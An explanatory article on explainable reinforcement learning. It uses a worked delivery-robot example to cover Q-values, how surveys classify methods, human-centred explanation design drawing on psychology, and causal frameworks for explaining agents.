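# Explainable reinforcement learning: methods, human-centred design and whether explanations help

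## Reinforcement learning and what there is to explain

Explainable reinforcement learning, or XRL, studies how to make the behaviour of agents that learn by trial and error understandable to people. An agent is a program that makes decisions, such as how to play Go, steer a car or route a robot through a building. Its designers choose a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise that score as the agent acts, so nobody specifies what it should do in each situation. The trained agent often works well but is hard to interpret, especially when a large neural network holds what it has learned. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that people who don't understand how an agent works find it hard to step in when they need to, or to trust that it will act safely.

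Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, which mostly deals with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Methods built for classifiers only partly apply to reinforcement learning, because an agent's choices affect the situations it faces later.

### States, actions, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent has to discover good actions by trying them, and an action can affect rewards that arrive much later. Sutton and Barto (2018) say in the opening chapter of their textbook that these two features distinguish reinforcement learning from other kinds of learning.

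Researchers usually model reinforcement learning problems mathematically as Markov decision processes. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its current situation, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state includes everything from the past that affects the future.

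A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. It may be a lookup table, a formula or a neural network, and it may give each action a probability instead of selecting one. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after each step. Training produces the policy by maximising the sum of these numbers.

The reward is a single number that has to capture everything the designer wants. A robot in a maze often receives a reward of −1 for every step before it exits, so the quickest escape earns the highest total. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding intermediate achievements, because a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

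The total reward from some moment onwards is the return. For a task with a clear end, such as one game or one trip, the return can be a plain sum. Many tasks have no end, and there designers usually discount, which means that they multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts as 8.1. Researchers study the discounted return more than any other kind, according to Barto in *Reinforcement Learning*. When γ is below 1, the discounted return stays finite even if bounded rewards continue forever.

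A Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. In symbols, for a policy π, a state s and an action a,

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. An agent that has the Q-values of the best possible policy needs no further planning. In each state it takes the action with the highest one.

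### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose that a robot carries a parcel from a depot to an office. It earns +10 for a delivery, −1 for every step and −30 for a fall, which ends the trip. There is no discounting. The short route takes 3 steps, but in training the robot slipped and fell on the last of them in one attempt out of ten. The long route takes 5 steps, all of them safe. The Q-values at the depot are then

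Q(short) = 0.9 × 10 − 3 × 1 − 0.1 × 30 = 9 − 3 − 3 = 3

Q(long) = 10 − 5 × 1 = 5

and the robot takes the long route.

How would it come by the figure 5? One common algorithm, Q-learning, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, "max" is the highest Q-value available there, and the learning rate α sets how far each guess moves. Let all guesses start at 0 and α be 0.5. On the robot's first trip by the long route, the last step brings −1 + 10 = 9, so the guess for that step rises from 0 to 4.5. The guess for the fourth step falls to −0.5, because that step brings only the −1 for walking. On the second trip, the fourth step leads to a state with a value of 4.5, so its guess rises to 1.5. Over further trips, the delivery reward raises the guesses for earlier and earlier steps, until they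 settle at 9 for the last step, 8, 7 and 6 for the steps before it, and 5 for the first.

The final number doesn't show which gains and losses produced it. A delivery minus five steps gives 5, but so would many other combinations. Someone who inspects the robot's values and finds a 3 and a 5 can tell which route it will take but learns almost nothing about why.

Design choices that an observer cannot see can also reverse the robot's behaviour. With γ at 0.8, the short route is worth 1.4 at the depot and the long one about 0.73, so the robot takes the risky short route even though the floors and rewards are unchanged.

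For a problem this small, a table can hold every Q-value. Larger problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network takes the state as input and either estimates the Q-values or outputs the action directly. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that following each parameter of such a network is intractable, and that even experts therefore cannot see how the agent perceives its surroundings or why it picks a given action.

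### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

An image classifier's task ends once it labels a photograph "cat". People can ask which parts of the photograph influenced that output and check it against a label supplied by a person.

The robot's turn into the long corridor differs from a classifier's prediction, first because it determines which states come next. Training methods for classifiers assume that examples are independent, but Bekkemoen (2023) points out in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* that this assumption fails for an agent. The robot took the detour because of something three steps down the other corridor, so an explanation that mentions only what it sensed at the depot leaves out the reason.

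Delay makes single outcomes misleading. The robot would collect 10 − 3 = 7 on nine short trips out of ten, which is more than the 5 from the long route, but it would collect −33 on the tenth. Someone who watched only a few short trips would probably conclude that taking the long route is a mistake.

"Long" is the correct action at the depot relative to a reward function and to everything that may follow, not because anybody labelled it correct. If the penalty for a fall were 5 instead of 30, the short route would be worth 9 − 3 − 0.5 = 5.5 and would be the better choice.

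An onlooker may not know the reward function. A visitor who sees the robot go past the short corridor cannot tell whether this is a sensible precaution or a fault. Qing and colleagues give the everyday example of a navigation system that confuses a driver by choosing an odd route to avoid congestion without giving a reason. People usually know what task a classifier performs and want to know how it does it. With an agent, they may first need to find out what it is trying to achieve. Even its designers may need to find this out, since the chess agent that goes after pieces is pursuing exactly the reward its designers wrote.

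### Scope, timing and fidelity

A local explanation explains one decision in one situation, such as why the robot took the long corridor this morning. A global explanation covers how the agent behaves across situations, such as how it weighs extra steps against the risk of a fall anywhere in the building.

Explanations also differ in when they arise. A built-in explanation, usually called "intrinsic" in the literature, comes from a policy that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree, in which a series of yes-or-no questions leads to an action. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. One common post-hoc method is to train a surrogate policy, which is a simpler, readable policy that imitates the original.

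Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two distinctions to sort methods into four groups. Most of the methods they found imitate and simplify a complex model, and few build a simple one from the start. They attribute this to a trade-off in which built-in explanations are accurate but the simple models that provide them perform worse. Bekkemoen's later evidence suggests a weaker trade-off. In several experiments, readable policies performed about as well as neural networks, but only where the state consisted of a few meaningful quantities. With raw images as input, or in more complex tasks, the decision trees grow too deep to read or the method does not apply directly.

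Even a perfectly readable policy can fail to show why an action is a good one. The robot's full policy at the depot, for example, is "take the long route". Bekkemoen notes that a policy need only map the current state to an action, so reading it does not reveal the consequences that made the action good.

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the agent's behaviour. For a surrogate policy, researchers often measure it as the share of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action. For explanations that point to important inputs or moments, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a test in which researchers remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops.

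An explanation can match an agent's actions and still be false. For example, "the robot never accepts a risk of falling" fits every trip the robot makes in this building. But if the long route took 8 steps, it would be worth 2, and the robot would choose the short route, worth 3, despite the risk of falling. Milani and colleagues similarly warn that explanations that imitate how a person would justify an action can be plausible and raise trust while having no connection to how the agent decides.

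### Where the field came from

Programs could explain their reasoning before neural networks made the need for explanations urgent. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, identified infections by applying several hundred if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, a revised version of a 1977 paper, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. The program kept a tree of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. When it asked a doctor whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed the goal one level up (to find the category of the organism), the conditions it had already established, and the rule that the missing answer would complete. Typing WHY again moved up another level. Typing HOW moved down the tree and showed which rules, or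 which of the doctor's earlier answers, had established a fact.

These explanations had complete fidelity, since they were the program's own reasoning printed in English, but they did not always justify its conclusions. One rule inferred the type of infection partly from the patient's living in California's San Joaquin Valley. MYCIN could display this rule but, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), had no representation of why it was correct. Similarly, the robot's 3 and 5 are the real grounds for its decision, but they do not justify it to anyone who lacks the background.

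Milani and colleagues trace the surge of interest in XRL to a four-year programme on explainable AI launched in May 2017 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Bekkemoen, who found few earlier studies, begins his systematic search in the same year. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the programme's two test problems. In one, an analyst receives recommendations from a classifier that searches large collections of images and video. In the other, an operator decides which missions to give an autonomous vehicle that learned its policy by reinforcement learning. Of the eleven teams that built explainable systems, six worked on the vehicle problem, including three that worked only on that problem.

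### How surveys divide the field

Surveys classify the methods in different ways. Puiutta and Veith took their categories from general work on explainable AI. Qing and colleagues object that such categories ignore components specific to reinforcement learning, such as the reward. Later surveys used their own categories. Decision-tree policies and reward decomposition show how much these classifications differ. Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into named parts, which for the robot are deliveries, steps and falls.

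| Survey | Main division | Decision-tree policy | Reward decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | feature importance; learning process; policy level | feature importance | learning process |
| Qing and colleagues | agent model; reward; state; task | agent model | reward |
| Bekkemoen | interpretable agent; intrinsic; post hoc | interpretable agent, or post hoc if it imitates a finished agent | intrinsic |
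| Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | policy; sequence; single action | policy | single action |

Milani and colleagues sort 49 papers by the source of the explanation. The feature-importance group concerns the immediate context of one action. The learning-process group draws on training experience or on parts of the decision process such as the reward, and the policy-level group describes long-term behaviour. This scheme brings out explanations that a classifier-based scheme tends to hide, in which an agent acts as it does because of something that happened in training. For the robot, that would be the slips it recorded on the short route.

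Qing and colleagues object that these categories overlap. For example, a policy written as a short program counts as feature importance but also conveys long-term goals. They instead sort methods by the component each makes understandable: the agent model (how the agent makes decisions), the reward, the state, or the breakdown of a task into subtasks. A reader who suspects a badly designed reward then knows where to look. Some overlap remains, and the surveyors have to choose one category for each method. They put methods that generate an altered state, in which the agent would act differently, under the agent model rather than the state.

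Bekkemoen classifies methods by what they require of the people who want to use them. Of his 189 studies, 18 concern agents simple enough to read, 61 alter the agent or its training so that explanations become available, and 112 leave the agent unchanged; a few studies count twice. He calls the second group "intrinsic", a term that usually refers to agents people can read as they stand. He gives those agents their own category and forms the intrinsic group by dividing what other surveys call post-hoc. A company that does not want to retrain a finished agent can use only the third group, which he calls post-hoc. It cannot use reward decomposition, which Puiutta and Veith had listed as post-hoc, because the designer has to split the reward before learning begins.

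Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and separates what a method explains from how it explains it. A method may explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of steps, or a single action. The sequence category is a useful addition to the usual split between local and global explanations. A question such as "Why did this trip take five steps?" doesn't fit naturally under either, because it concerns more than one decision but less than the robot's whole behaviour. Saulières puts decision trees under policy because the readable policy is the main product and explanations of single actions follow from it. Milani and colleagues start from the single actions, and so place decision trees under explanations of actions instead.

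The counts also depend on such decisions. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly, three times Bekkemoen's 18. The gap is due partly to later papers and partly to different inclusion rules. Bekkemoen leaves out work in which readability is a by-product, while Saulières includes 20 papers on policies built from sub-policies, only 12 of which aim at interpretability. Neither figure is a good measure of how much effort has gone into readable agents.

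Cheng and colleagues add a level for training data, which brings in a newer use of reinforcement learning. Developers now apply it to large language models, rewarding outputs that people prefer, and researchers have tried to identify which training examples shaped the result. Influence functions, one family of methods, estimate how a model would change if one example were removed or given more weight. Cheng and colleagues report that these methods have performed poorly on language models, possibly because a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

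None of these divisions starts from the explainee, the person who receives the explanation. Bekkemoen comes closest by matching his categories to six questions people ask, including how the agent works, why it did not do something else, and how to get it to do something. Puiutta and Veith had already complained in 2020 that the methods they reviewed often neglected the human side. Only 12 of the 49 papers Milani and colleagues examined include a study with users.

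## The case for designing explanations around the people who use them

Since 2017, Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, and several colleagues have argued that anyone who designs an explanation should begin with the explainee. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation passes from one party to another, so it succeeds only when the recipient understands.
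2. Researchers tend to build explanations that suit themselves, and most recipients are not researchers.
3. People ask for, select and judge explanations in regular ways, which psychologists and philosophers have studied for decades.
4. Therefore, design should start from what a particular explainee wants to know and end with a test on that explainee.

The first premise comes from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who wrote in 1990, "Someone explains something to someone." On this view, a list of causes, such as a printout of the delivery robot's Q-values, is not yet an explanation.

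*Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) supports the second premise with a small count of papers from a workshop's reading list. Of the 17 listed papers about explainable AI, one derived its method from research on how people explain, four others cited such research without building on it, and four tested their explanations on people. The scan was only illustrative, and its scores do not measure quality. One well-regarded method for explaining classifiers scored zero for its use of social science, although it had been tested in a series of experiments with people.

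Research on reinforcement learning looked little better four years later. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 25 studies, 16 of which took their examples from video games, and named the lack of user studies as a main limitation. This doesn't prove that the explanations failed, but it meant that few researchers could tell whether they worked.

### What people expect from an explanation

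To support the third premise, Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications. He reports four main findings: explanations are contrastive, people select them from many possible causes, causes satisfy people more than probabilities do, and explaining is a social act.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" In the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, the event that happened is the "fact" and the alternative that someone expected is the "foil". People often leave the foil unspoken. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

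A visitor who asks why the robot took the long corridor probably has the short one in mind. According to Lipton, a good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. The reward for a delivery is the same on both routes, so it can't explain the choice. The risk of a fall in the short corridor can, because it outweighs the two extra steps in the long one. A colleague who remembers the robot using the short corridor last month has a different foil, the robot's earlier behaviour. If the floor was just as slippery then, the visitor's answer doesn't help the colleague, who needs to know what has changed since.

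Miller reports that the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber think some "why" questions have no foil. These questions come from plain curiosity and call for a full causal explanation, while contrastive questions usually follow a surprise. Even on this view, people are likely to ask a contrastive question when a robot doesn't take the obvious route.

An explanation has to select among causes because even small events have many. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants a story about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. The story is a few paragraphs long, but the causal chain behind the accident has over 20 events and 30 causes. When asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only", participants who read that Jones had taken an unusual route home tended to wish away the route, while those who read that he had left early tended to wish away the early start. Participants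 asked to sympathise with the truck driver's family more often wished away the driver's actions. People favour abnormal causes, and their choice also depends on whose perspective they take.

The robot's detour has many causes too, including the lengths of the corridors, the reward for a delivery, the lack of discounting and the slips in training. Most people would expect an explanation to mention the slips, because robots do not fall on most floors. The lack of discounting matters just as much, but a person waiting for a parcel would not think to mention it.

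Miller argues that statistics alone leave people unsatisfied. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class did too. Similarly, saying that the robot takes the long route on every trip doesn't explain why. It is better to say that one attempt in ten on the short route ended in a fall, but a visitor may then ask what makes the robot fall. The robot's Q-values reflect how often it lost points near the end of the short corridor, but they don't identify whether the cause was floor polish, a leak or a worn wheel. A designer who wants to give the underlying cause has to add information that the robot never had.

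Finally, explaining is part of a conversation, in which people try to be truthful, brief, relevant and clear. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about someone charged with assault after a school fight, then explained his behaviour to another person by choosing causes they thought that person did not already know. Similarly, an office worker who doesn't know that the short corridor is slippery needs to be told so, while the caretaker who mops it may only need to hear how heavily the robot's reward function penalises a fall.

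Irrelevant detail can weaken an explanation. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions, apparently because they assumed the facts mattered. The effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been picked at random. Adding the robot's battery level and the parcel's weight to an explanation may therefore weaken the part about the falls.

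Most of these experiments concern people explaining human behaviour, accidents or illnesses. Miller expects the same habits to carry over to machines, partly because of a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose participants described two triangles and a circle moving on a screen as if they had intentions and personalities. That experiment is good evidence about what people attribute to moving objects, but much weaker evidence about which explanations would help them predict a trained agent, so designers still need to test explanations on the people who will use them.

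### Different audiences need different explanations

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that researchers should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. They distinguish between people who create a system, operate it, make decisions with it, are subject to those decisions, have their data in it, or examine it afterwards. One person can hold several of these roles. For example, someone who follows a phone's driving directions operates the system, makes the decision and is affected by the result.

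For the delivery robot, five audiences matter most.

| Audience | Likely question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the policy reflect the reward function I meant to write? | The Q-values, the penalty for a fall, the discount factor and the record of falls in training |
| Domain expert, such as the building's safety officer | Is one fall in ten realistic for that floor? | Where and under what conditions the robot slipped |
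| Operator, such as a dispatcher | Should I override the robot today? | How it trades extra steps against the risk of a fall |
| Affected person, such as an office worker | Why is my parcel taking longer? | The short corridor is slippery, so the robot goes round |
| Investigator | What led to this particular fall? | A timed log of what the robot sensed, how it ranked its options and what it did |

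Suppose the developer meant to set the penalty for a fall at 5, which would have sent the robot down the short route, but typed 30. The office worker's explanation is still accurate, since the robot does go round because of the slippery floor, but it does not reveal the mistake. The developer needs to see the number 30, which would mean nothing to most people waiting for a parcel. An investigator needs to know what happened at 10:42 on a particular morning, which a general account of how the robot chooses routes does not establish.

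Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft engineering standard that rates transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot that answers its user's questions in plain language can score well for users but badly for investigators, who need something like an aircraft's flight recorder.

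A person's role does not fully determine what they need from an explanation. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) also describes people by their objectives, one of which is contesting a decision. An office worker who is merely curious about the route needs only to know about the slippery floor, but one who wants the route changed has a reason to ask who decided that a fall should be penalised as heavily as 30 steps. Audiences may also have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a lender who worries that applicants will game a system if they understand it too well.

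### The design cycle

In practice, the argument calls for a cycle of finding out what the explainee wants to know, studying how people answer questions of that kind, building something that answers in a similar way, and testing and revising it.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, followed most of these steps for agents that play the strategy game StarCraft II. They chose to answer "why" and "why not" questions because an earlier study had found that people ask these most often. They drew on psychology for the finding that people explain actions mainly by citing goals, and for the rule that an answer to "why not" should mention only what differs between the fact and the foil. (Some of the same researchers later gathered their own evidence by analysing 240 explanations that people gave.) They then built a system on these principles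 and tested it with 120 participants. It helped people predict the agent's actions better than the alternatives did, but its effect on trust was not statistically significant.

For the delivery robot, a designer might learn that staff mostly ask why it avoids the short corridor. After listening to how a caretaker explains a colleague's similar detour, the designer drafts the explanation "It avoids the short corridor because the floor there is slippery." To test the draft, the designer shows staff a plan of another floor with the same slippery corridor, where the long route takes 8 steps, and asks which way the robot will go. Anyone who relies on the draft will probably say the long way. But the robot would take the slippery corridor, because a detour of that length outweighs the risk of a fall. A better explanation is "It will go three steps out of its way to avoid the slippery floor, but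 not five."

The designer finds the flaw only because the test includes a case in which the draft gives the wrong prediction. If the test had instead asked staff how satisfied they were, the first draft might well have passed. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes work in which Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and a co-author similarly argue that researchers should specify how people will use an explanation, then design and evaluate it for that use. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object that researchers often declare an explanation successful based on participants' opinions, without testing it for its goal and audience. They want tests of actionability, an explanation's ability to change what a person does.

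Such tests take time and money. Miller and colleagues accept that not every paper needs one, and that substitutes for human participants are valid for evaluating ideas at an early stage.

### Explanations that are plausible and false

One serious objection is that designing around human habits may produce explanations people like but which misdescribe the agent. Some of the research behind the third premise supports this worry. Tania Lombrozo gave participants a patient's symptoms and two explanations, a single disease or a combination of diseases. Many preferred the single disease even when the figures they received made the combination more likely. A designer who gives people the explanation they prefer will sometimes give them the less likely one.

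People can also feel that they understand when they have learned nothing. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites an experiment in which participants believed they understood explanations that contained no useful information. Language models make such explanations easy to produce. Sarkar (2024) uses the word "exoplanations" for statements that look like explanations of an AI system's output but cannot reflect the mechanism that produced it.

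Miller's 2017 review is not entirely consistent about whether a good explanation must be true. In one passage, he suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to make people trust a system and act in some positive way, though he concedes that the explainer and the explainee then have different goals. Elsewhere, he treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. The second position is much easier to defend, because someone who trusts a robot for a false reason will misjudge it as soon as that reason stops matching its behaviour.

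Explainees can be satisfied with an unfaithful explanation, since they usually have no way to compare it with the agent's workings. Fidelity therefore has to be a separate requirement. The designer has to check first which causes match the agent's workings, and then choose from those the ones the explainee needs. The IEEE draft standard combines fidelity and relevance to the explainee by defining transparency as information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the person who receives it.

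An explanation that gives a true cause can still mislead people. "The floor there is slippery" is true, but it led staff to the wrong prediction because it left out the trade-off. Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied this difficulty with a song recommender, varying how correct and how complete its explanations were. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave participants the most accurate mental models, but required more attention. When the researchers had to sacrifice one quality, completeness helped more than correctness, although incorrect explanations reduced trust. They advised making explanations correct and complete without overwhelming people, and left designers to find the balance.

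### Intentions the agent may not have

People usually explain behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. "The robot wants to avoid a fall because it believes the floor is slippery" sounds natural, but the robot has only two Q-values, 3 and 5. Miller notes that psychologists use this vocabulary to describe how people make sense of behaviour, whether or not it describes what causes the behaviour. Some AI systems store explicit goals and plans, and he points out that this language fits them fairly well, but a table of Q-values contains neither goals nor plans.

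A reasonable reply is to keep everyday wording where it corresponds to something in the agent. "Wants to avoid a fall" can stand for a reward function that penalises falls, but "believes the floor is slippery" corresponds to much less, because a low Q-value does not represent a floor.

Small changes in wording help here. Bertram Malle's research on how people explain behaviour shows that "she went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker also believes the key is there, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" does not. If someone has repaired the floor since the robot's training, the explanation "because the floor is slippery" is false. "Because it slipped there in training" is still true, attributes no belief to the robot and lets the dispatcher see that retraining might help.

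### Developers as users, and the case for readable policies

The complaint that researchers design explanations for themselves is weaker if developers are the main users. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) found that most of the explanations organisations deploy help engineers to debug a model, rather than helping the people affected by its decisions. Q-values and technical plots may be exactly what these engineers need.

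Building explanations for engineers is compatible with the argument, which requires only that an explanation suit its recipient. The problem arises when researchers build a tool for debugging and present it as a way to help the public trust a system. Bhatt and colleagues' finding may mean that engineers need explanations most, or that organisations have little to offer anyone else. The same study reports that the limitations of current techniques hamper their use for end users.

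Other critics would rather do without separate explanations. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) sets out their complaint that a post-hoc explanation does not reveal what is inside the original model, which still makes the decisions. A readable policy avoids this problem because people can directly read the policy that chooses the actions. This is a strong reason to prefer one in high-stakes uses where it performs well enough.

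A readable policy can still leave out the reason for an action, and it can contain far more than the person receiving the explanation needs. A large decision tree may have dozens of conditions when that person needs only one. Miller suggests giving even readable models a second model used only for explanation, but designers would again have to check the second model's fidelity to the first.

### Whether people use explanations at all

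Miller himself later questioned the assumption, behind much of this work, that people who receive a recommendation and an explanation will think about both. His 2023 paper describes a study in which expert board-game players had an AI assistant. Many did not really engage with its recommendations, and adding explanations made no significant difference to their decisions. Other experiments found that explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

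Miller proposes that systems give evidence for and against the options a person is considering, instead of defending a recommendation. Suppose a building manager is deciding whether robots may use the short corridor. The system would report that this route saves two steps per trip and that one trip in ten ends in a fall, and the manager would draw the conclusion. Miller intends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. It suits the manager's decision better than the robot's choice of route on each trip.

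In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea. Participants who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than those given recommendations or explanations alone. They were also slightly more likely than those given recommendations to disregard the system when it was right.

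## Frameworks that say what a full explanation contains

A designer who starts from the explainee still has to know what an explanation could include. Staff who ask about the delivery robot's detour might want to know about the floor, the penalty for a fall, the building's rules or the robot's record in that corridor. Several research groups have developed frameworks that set out such options. One group started from how people explain each other's behaviour. Others started from what helps a person judge a machine's output, the stages of building an agent, or a pattern of behaviour that somebody finds puzzling.

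### The everyday network of causes

The most detailed framework takes its structure from psychology. Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others’ behavior*, proposed a "causal explanation network", a map of the causes people consider for each type of behaviour. It has seven categories:

- goals
- dispositions, which are lasting traits, attitudes or skills
- temporary states, such as fear or hunger
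- intentional actions
- outcomes, such as passing an exam
- events that nobody intended, such as a flooded basement
- stimulus attributes, which are features of whatever the behaviour is directed at, such as the difficulty of the exam

Thirteen rules link the categories. Goals explain actions, and temporary states or higher goals explain goals. For example, John calls a friend because he wants to invite him over, and he wants to do that because he is bored. Nothing in the network explains a disposition or a stimulus attribute, so an explanation stops when it reaches one, such as "he is a dull person" or "the exam was too difficult".

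To test the network, Böhm and Pfister asked 50 psychology students to explain 20 short descriptions of behaviour each. At least two of three raters agreed on a category for 913 of the 1,000 explanations. The network's rules fitted the explanations less well than its categories did. Only goals link directly to actions, but just 28 of the 184 classified explanations of actions cited a goal, while 60 cited a temporary state. Böhm and Pfister count those 60 as compatible with the network because temporary states lead to actions through goals. This test is generous, since five of the seven categories lead to an action by some path. In a second experiment, people gave explanations that followed the rules more often and more quickly than explanations that broke them.

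The network describes common-sense folk theories, which Böhm and Pfister say could be completely wrong as science. This isn't a problem when studying how people explain things, but it is a serious one for anyone who uses the network to explain a machine.

### The Causal XRL Framework

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) adapted the network to agents, keeping seven nodes but renaming three, and called the result the Causal XRL Framework. "Broad-XAI" is their term for explanations that combine several parts of a system into one coherent account for the person receiving it.

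"Temporary state" became "disposition", because in reinforcement learning "state" already means the agent's current situation. The node for lasting traits then needed a new name and became "expectation", which covers what other people expect of the agent, including laws, business rules and unwritten conventions, such as keeping out of a doctor's way in an emergency ward. "Stimulus attribute" became "perception", which covers the state the agent receives and anything it infers from that state.

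| Node | Name in the everyday network | What it covers in an agent | Level of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Stimulus attribute | The state, and whatever the agent extracts or infers from it | Zero |
| Expectation | Disposition | Rules and conventions that others want the agent to follow | Nth |
| Disposition | Temporary state | A passing internal condition, such as a changed setting or a crossed safety threshold | First |
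| Goal | Goal | What the agent is currently pursuing | First |
| Event | Event | Something outside the agent's control, such as a wheel slipping or another actor's move | Second |
| Action | Action | What the agent does | Zero |
| Outcome | Outcome | The resulting change in the surroundings or in the agent | Zero |

Replacing traits with expectations changes the framework's content, because a trait belongs to the person who acts, whereas an expectation belongs to other people and affects an agent only if the agent represents it somehow. Dazeley and colleagues treat the two as essentially the same, but the experiments with students tested only traits. Students who imagined watching someone else cited traits about twice as often as students who imagined acting themselves (99 times against 47). A visitor watching the robot is also an observer and may well conclude that it is "a cautious robot",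 but the adapted framework has no node for such a lasting trait.

### Levels of explanation

The levels in the table come from *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021). The paper adapts them from research on animal cognition, which grades behaviour by how much intention lies behind it.

A zero-order explanation covers only the agent's reaction to its input, for example, that the robot was at the depot, where the long route has the higher Q-value. A first-order explanation adds the agent's current goal or disposition, such as putting safety ahead of speed on this trip. A second-order explanation includes what the agent predicts others will do, such as a caretaker who is about to step into the corridor. An Nth-order explanation covers how the agent has changed its behaviour to match what it believes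 others expect, perhaps that robots keep off a floor while someone is mopping it. Meta-explanations describe the process that produced the explanation. The robot's software might report that it mentioned the floor because the risk of a fall is the largest difference between the two routes.

Dazeley and colleagues place events at the second, or "social", level because an agent can recognise an unplanned event only if it can predict what would have happened without it, which often means modelling other actors. This placement is a little awkward because the reasoning fits the caretaker better than a wet patch of floor, which has no intentions to predict.

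### One trip through the network

The delivery robot described so far would leave most of the network unused because it has one fixed reward function, never switches goals and has no model of caretakers or rules. Its explanation goes from perception (it is at the depot) to action (it takes the long route) to outcome (the parcel arrives after five steps).

Dazeley and colleagues provide a simplified framework for agents like this, with only those three nodes and a dotted line from perception straight to action. They think it covers most existing work. It allows for zero-order answers to questions about what the agent perceived, why it chose an action, why it didn't choose another, what would have made it choose that other action, and how its choice affected the outcome.

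They leave out the goal because users often know an agent's single goal or can work it out by watching, and designers can mention it if not. Everyone in the office knows that the robot delivers parcels, but hardly anyone knows that a fall is penalised as much as 30 steps, and that ratio determines its route.

To fill the whole network, the robot needs more equipment. Suppose it has a camera and a floor sensor, can switch its priority between speed and safety, and stores a rule from the building manager that robots keep off floors during mopping. One morning's trip then goes as follows:

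1. **Perception:** the sensor detects water in the short corridor, and the camera picks up a caretaker with a mop.
2. **Expectation:** the manager's rule applies.
3. **Disposition:** the water reading crosses a safety threshold, and the robot's priority switches from speed to safety.
4. **Goal:** the robot now aims to reach the office without crossing the wet floor.
5. **Action:** it takes the long route.
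6. **Event:** someone has left a trolley in the way, and going round it takes two more steps.
7. **Outcome:** the parcel arrives after seven steps.

Few people would want to hear all of this. Dazeley and colleagues give the example of a person explaining their scratched hands. The person could mention being clumsy, fearing injury, trying to break the fall and reaching out, but they can just say that they tripped, and the listener fills in the rest. For the robot, the right shortcut depends on the foil, which is the trip the listener expected. It should mention the trolley if they expected the usual five-step trip, and the mopping if they expected the three-step trip.

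Some important causes are hard to place. The original robot avoids the short corridor because it fell there on one training attempt in ten. Those falls are neither something it perceives at the depot nor an event on today's trip. The penalty of 30 is easier to place because Dazeley and colleagues regard a fixed reward function as the designer's expectation written into the agent. But they see little need to explain hard-coded expectations, even though a developer who typed 30 instead of 5 needs that explanation.

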